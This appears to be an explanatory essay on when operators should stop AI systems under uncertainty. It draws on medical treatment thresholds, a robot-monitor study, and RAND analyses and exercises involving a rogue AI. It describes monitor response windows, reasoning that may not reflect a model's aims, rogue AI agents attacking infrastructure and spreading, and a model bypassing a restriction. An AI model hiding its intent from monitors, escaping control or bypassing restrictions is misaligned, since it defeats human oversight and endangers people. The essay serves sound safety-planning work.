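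The calculation so far assumes that the check is always right. Suppose instead that it misses a real intruder 20% of the time, and that a missed intruder goes on to do $50 million of damage. When the danger is real, waiting now costs 10 + (0.8 × 2) + (0.2 × 50), or $21.6 million. The threshold falls from 17% to 9% if stopping ensures that the intruder is found. If the company would restart after the same weak check, however, it runs the same risk of missing the intruder after a stop, and the threshold goes back to about 17%. Doubts about the check therefore justify an earlier stop only if staff use the outage to investigate more thoroughly.

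Some dangers are too rare for a quick check to rule out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many tests a regulator would need if releasing an unsafe AI model were 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, and the regulator initially thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model does harm in 1 test out of 100, the regulator needs at least 915 tests, all without harm. If it does harm in 1 out of 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097.

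The partial stop may fail too. If it has a 50% chance of working, it prevents 40% of the harm on average, and the range in which it is the best choice shrinks from 4–42% to about 8–21%. It could be worse than waiting if it only alerts the intruder, who then works faster.

OpenAI, for example, limits the wait by aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a dangerous model could have about an hour to act, and h has to cover the damage it could do in that time. The check also relies partly on the model's written reasoning. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) notes that this reasoning does not always accurately show what a model is trying to do.

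### How doctors set the threshold

Doctors face a similar choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced the threshold calculation to medicine in 1975. In a later version with two thresholds, a doctor does nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower one, treats at once if it is above the upper one, and orders a test if it is in between (*Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*). An operator's partial stop serves much the same purpose as the test, but it also limits the damage while the check goes on.

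Doctors seem to wait for more certainty before treating tuberculosis than the balance of harms justifies. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of when to treat suspected cases. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and of the drugs mostly put the threshold at about a 2 to 3% probability of tuberculosis, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20 to 50%.

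One explanation is that people feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. The doctors appeared to give more weight to a death from unnecessary treatment than to one from untreated tuberculosis. In a Rwandan study, including regret and the cost of treatment raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% participants gave by intuition. An operator who would take the blame for a needless shutdown, but not for an intruder, has the same reason to wait too long.

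The doctors may also have known something the formula left out. Clinics with few staff and little money can't treat everyone who has a 3% chance of tuberculosis. When an operator's instinct is far from the calculated answer, it makes sense to look for a missing cost before deciding that the instinct is wrong.

In a South African study of imaginary patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis, doctors were willing to treat at a much lower chance of disease when the case was urgent. Their choices implied that they would treat a stable hospital patient once the chance of tuberculosis passed about 80%, and an unstable one once it passed 3.4%. Even with a rapid test available, these figures imply that they would treat the unstable patient without waiting for a result once the chance passed 23%, compared with 97% for the stable patient.

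### Alarms that are right but not worth acting on

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) used simulated robot arms to test whether a good enough alarm justifies a stop. They saved the state of each attempt at a task every few steps, then replayed it from those points with different responses, 128,340 times in all. They also calculated the loss from abandoning an attempt and starting again, using the loss from one reset as the unit.

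One monitor raised an alarm when the robot arm had hardly moved for some time. In the main test of one robot model, about 14% of attempts failed. The monitor caught 88% of those failures and wrongly flagged 7% of the successes, so roughly two-thirds of its alarms were right. Stopping the arm at these alarms still had a worse overall result than never stopping it.

This is because the alarms came late, on average 133 steps into an attempt that would time out at 220. Ending a doomed attempt then saved only the remaining time, equivalent to about 0.09 resets, while ending a good attempt lost the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. With those figures as h and C, the threshold is about 93%, and alarms that are right two times in three fall well short of it. Even a detector that spotted every failure at the start could interrupt only 2.0 to 3.3% of the successful attempts before stopping did more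 harm than good.

A milder response, in which the robot arm paused, backed off and tried again, cut the added losses from acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but in the main tests acting still did not clearly beat doing nothing. With a deliberately weakened robot that failed about a third of the time, stopping on another monitor's alarms reduced losses slightly in some tests.

Every failure in the study was a timeout, so these robots could only waste time. If a failing robot might injure someone, h would be far larger and the threshold far lower. The result is still a useful warning for anyone who sets up an automatic shutdown and judges it only by how many failures it detects.

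### Shutting down the internet

The extreme case is a rogue AI that has spread worldwide and threatens very large numbers of people. Here both h and C are enormous. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) looked at three measures the United States might be able to take quickly and alone: damaging electronics over wide areas with electromagnetic pulses, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one.

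Vermeer found serious problems with all three. An internet shutdown would severely disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and other essential services. It probably wouldn't work completely either, because engineers built the internet to keep running when parts of it fail, and a capable AI might find other routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without the internet to coordinate.

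The pulse might damage well-shielded data centres less than the power grid that everyone else needs. The specialised programs would do less collateral damage, but they are speculative and might get out of control themselves. Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one is far more important than any of these responses.

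The simple formula assumes that a stop ends the danger, which Vermeer doubts. It needs another term. Let L be the loss if the AI wins, R₀ the chance that people defeat it without the shutdown, and R₁ the chance that they defeat it with the shutdown. If C is the shutdown's own damage, the shutdown is worth ordering only when

p × (R₁ − R₀) × L > C

Suppose p is 10%, L is $200 trillion and C is $1 trillion. If the shutdown raises the chance of success from 30% to 40%, it prevents $2 trillion of expected loss, so it is worth the cost. If it raises the chance only to 32%, it prevents $0.4 trillion, which is less than it costs. If it lowers the chance to 25%, because engineers can no longer communicate or run their own computers, it adds $1 trillion of expected loss to the $1 trillion of damage.

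Vermeer makes this point about the pulse, which would do more harm than good unless it reduced the AI's ability to threaten people more than it reduced people's ability to respond. The same test applies to the broadest class of emergency shutdown that Gruetzemacher proposes. Backup power and communications make a shutdown easier to justify because they lower C and raise R₁.

Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to one data centre, but thought they would probably be better than a pulse whenever officials could identify the target. He also assumed officials had already established that the threat was likely, imminent and catastrophic, which may be the hardest part in practice.

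### Acting without knowing the cause

RAND ran four exercises in 2025 in which officials and analysts had to respond to an attack before they knew who or what was behind it. About 50 people, roughly a third of them current or former US government officials, played the president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, "Robot Insurgency". A cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading worldwide.

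The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed, and many of those responses ruled each other out. If China had attacked, they wanted to move forces quickly to deter it elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted China's help to lock down networks, which would be very hard to get while moving forces to deter China.

A single probability p can't describe this situation. Suppose officials think the attacker is equally likely to be a hostile state or a rogue AI. Mobilising against the state saves 30 lives if the state is responsible, but loses 40 if the AI is, because it destroys the cooperation they need. On average, mobilising loses 5 lives. Isolating the suspect data centres saves 10 lives in either case, so it is the better choice until officials know more, although it is not the best response to either attacker.

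The players looked for measures of this kind, which they called "no-regret" responses. Their list included isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The name is not quite accurate, because isolating a data centre could still cut off a hospital. But such a step would be useful against several attackers, and officials could reverse it.

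Fear of another attack pushed the players the other way. They said uncertainty about what might come next would make them favour more aggressive preventive action, even if it was disruptive. The formula partly supports this, because a likely second attack increases h. But the players also said they didn't know what wider effects their emergency measures would have, so they were leaning towards a stop without a good estimate of C.

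They asked for ways to shut down particular systems instead of all of them, and doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown. Some thought the public might help by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that people might destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery.

Smith and colleagues ran these two-hour exercises to find gaps in preparation. The exercises can't show how real leaders would behave with lives at stake, but they suggest that even experienced people would spend much of the first week arguing about the cause, which would make measures that suit several causes especially valuable.

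### Could a tiny chance of catastrophe justify any stop?

If h is large enough, the break-even threshold falls almost to zero. Suppose a full stop costs $2 million and the danger could cost $200 trillion, or nearly two years of the world's output. By this formula, the company should stop if the chance of the danger is one in 100 million. Almost any rumour would be enough to justify a stop, and someone who wanted the system off would only have to imagine a worse disaster.

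*Removable Defects* (2026) describes the same effect in automatic detectors, which have to move "toward paranoia" as the possible loss grows. Philosophers call an extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward.

Ignoring all small probabilities would be a poor answer, because it would mean never preparing for unlikely catastrophes. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) uses a definition of catastrophic risk, from the legal scholar Richard Posner, that covers events of "low or unknown probability" with enormous losses.

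The size of the danger strengthens the case for a stop only if the stop would work. In the formula for the internet shutdown, L is multiplied by R₁ − R₀, the difference the shutdown makes. If the shutdown makes no difference, no L is large enough to justify it. If it leaves people less able to respond, a larger L makes it look worse. Someone who calls for a drastic stop therefore has to explain how it would end the danger and how people would cope afterwards.

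Drastic stops also carry a small risk of catastrophe. Vermeer warns that other nuclear powers could mistake an electromagnetic pulse for the start of a war and retaliate. A long internet shutdown might interrupt food supplies. Anyone who counts a one-in-a-million chance that the AI destroys civilisation must also count a one-in-a-million chance that the shutdown does. When both figures are guesses, nobody can tell which is larger, so the decision should probably rest on the more ordinary and certain harm of the stop.

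A company that stops whenever the chance of danger reaches one in a thousand may stop 1,000 times for each real danger. The formula accounts for these false alarms if every stop does the same harm, but a second stop in the same month would do more harm because clinics would not yet have rebuilt their cash. After many false alarms, staff may also take the warnings less seriously.

These replies only partly answer the objection. If a stop would clearly work and people could survive it, a large enough danger still justifies it, even when that danger is very unlikely. That seems right when stopping does little harm, such as pausing a model that only its developer uses. It is much harder to accept for a payment network or a power grid, where someone could make the same argument every day.

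A risk that is the same every day is no reason to stop today rather than another day. It may be a reason not to build the system, or to replace it over several years, which would give everyone time to prepare and do far less harm than an abrupt freeze. Before an emergency stop, the operator should want some sign that the danger has grown, such as an alert nobody can explain or a model that has bypassed a restriction.
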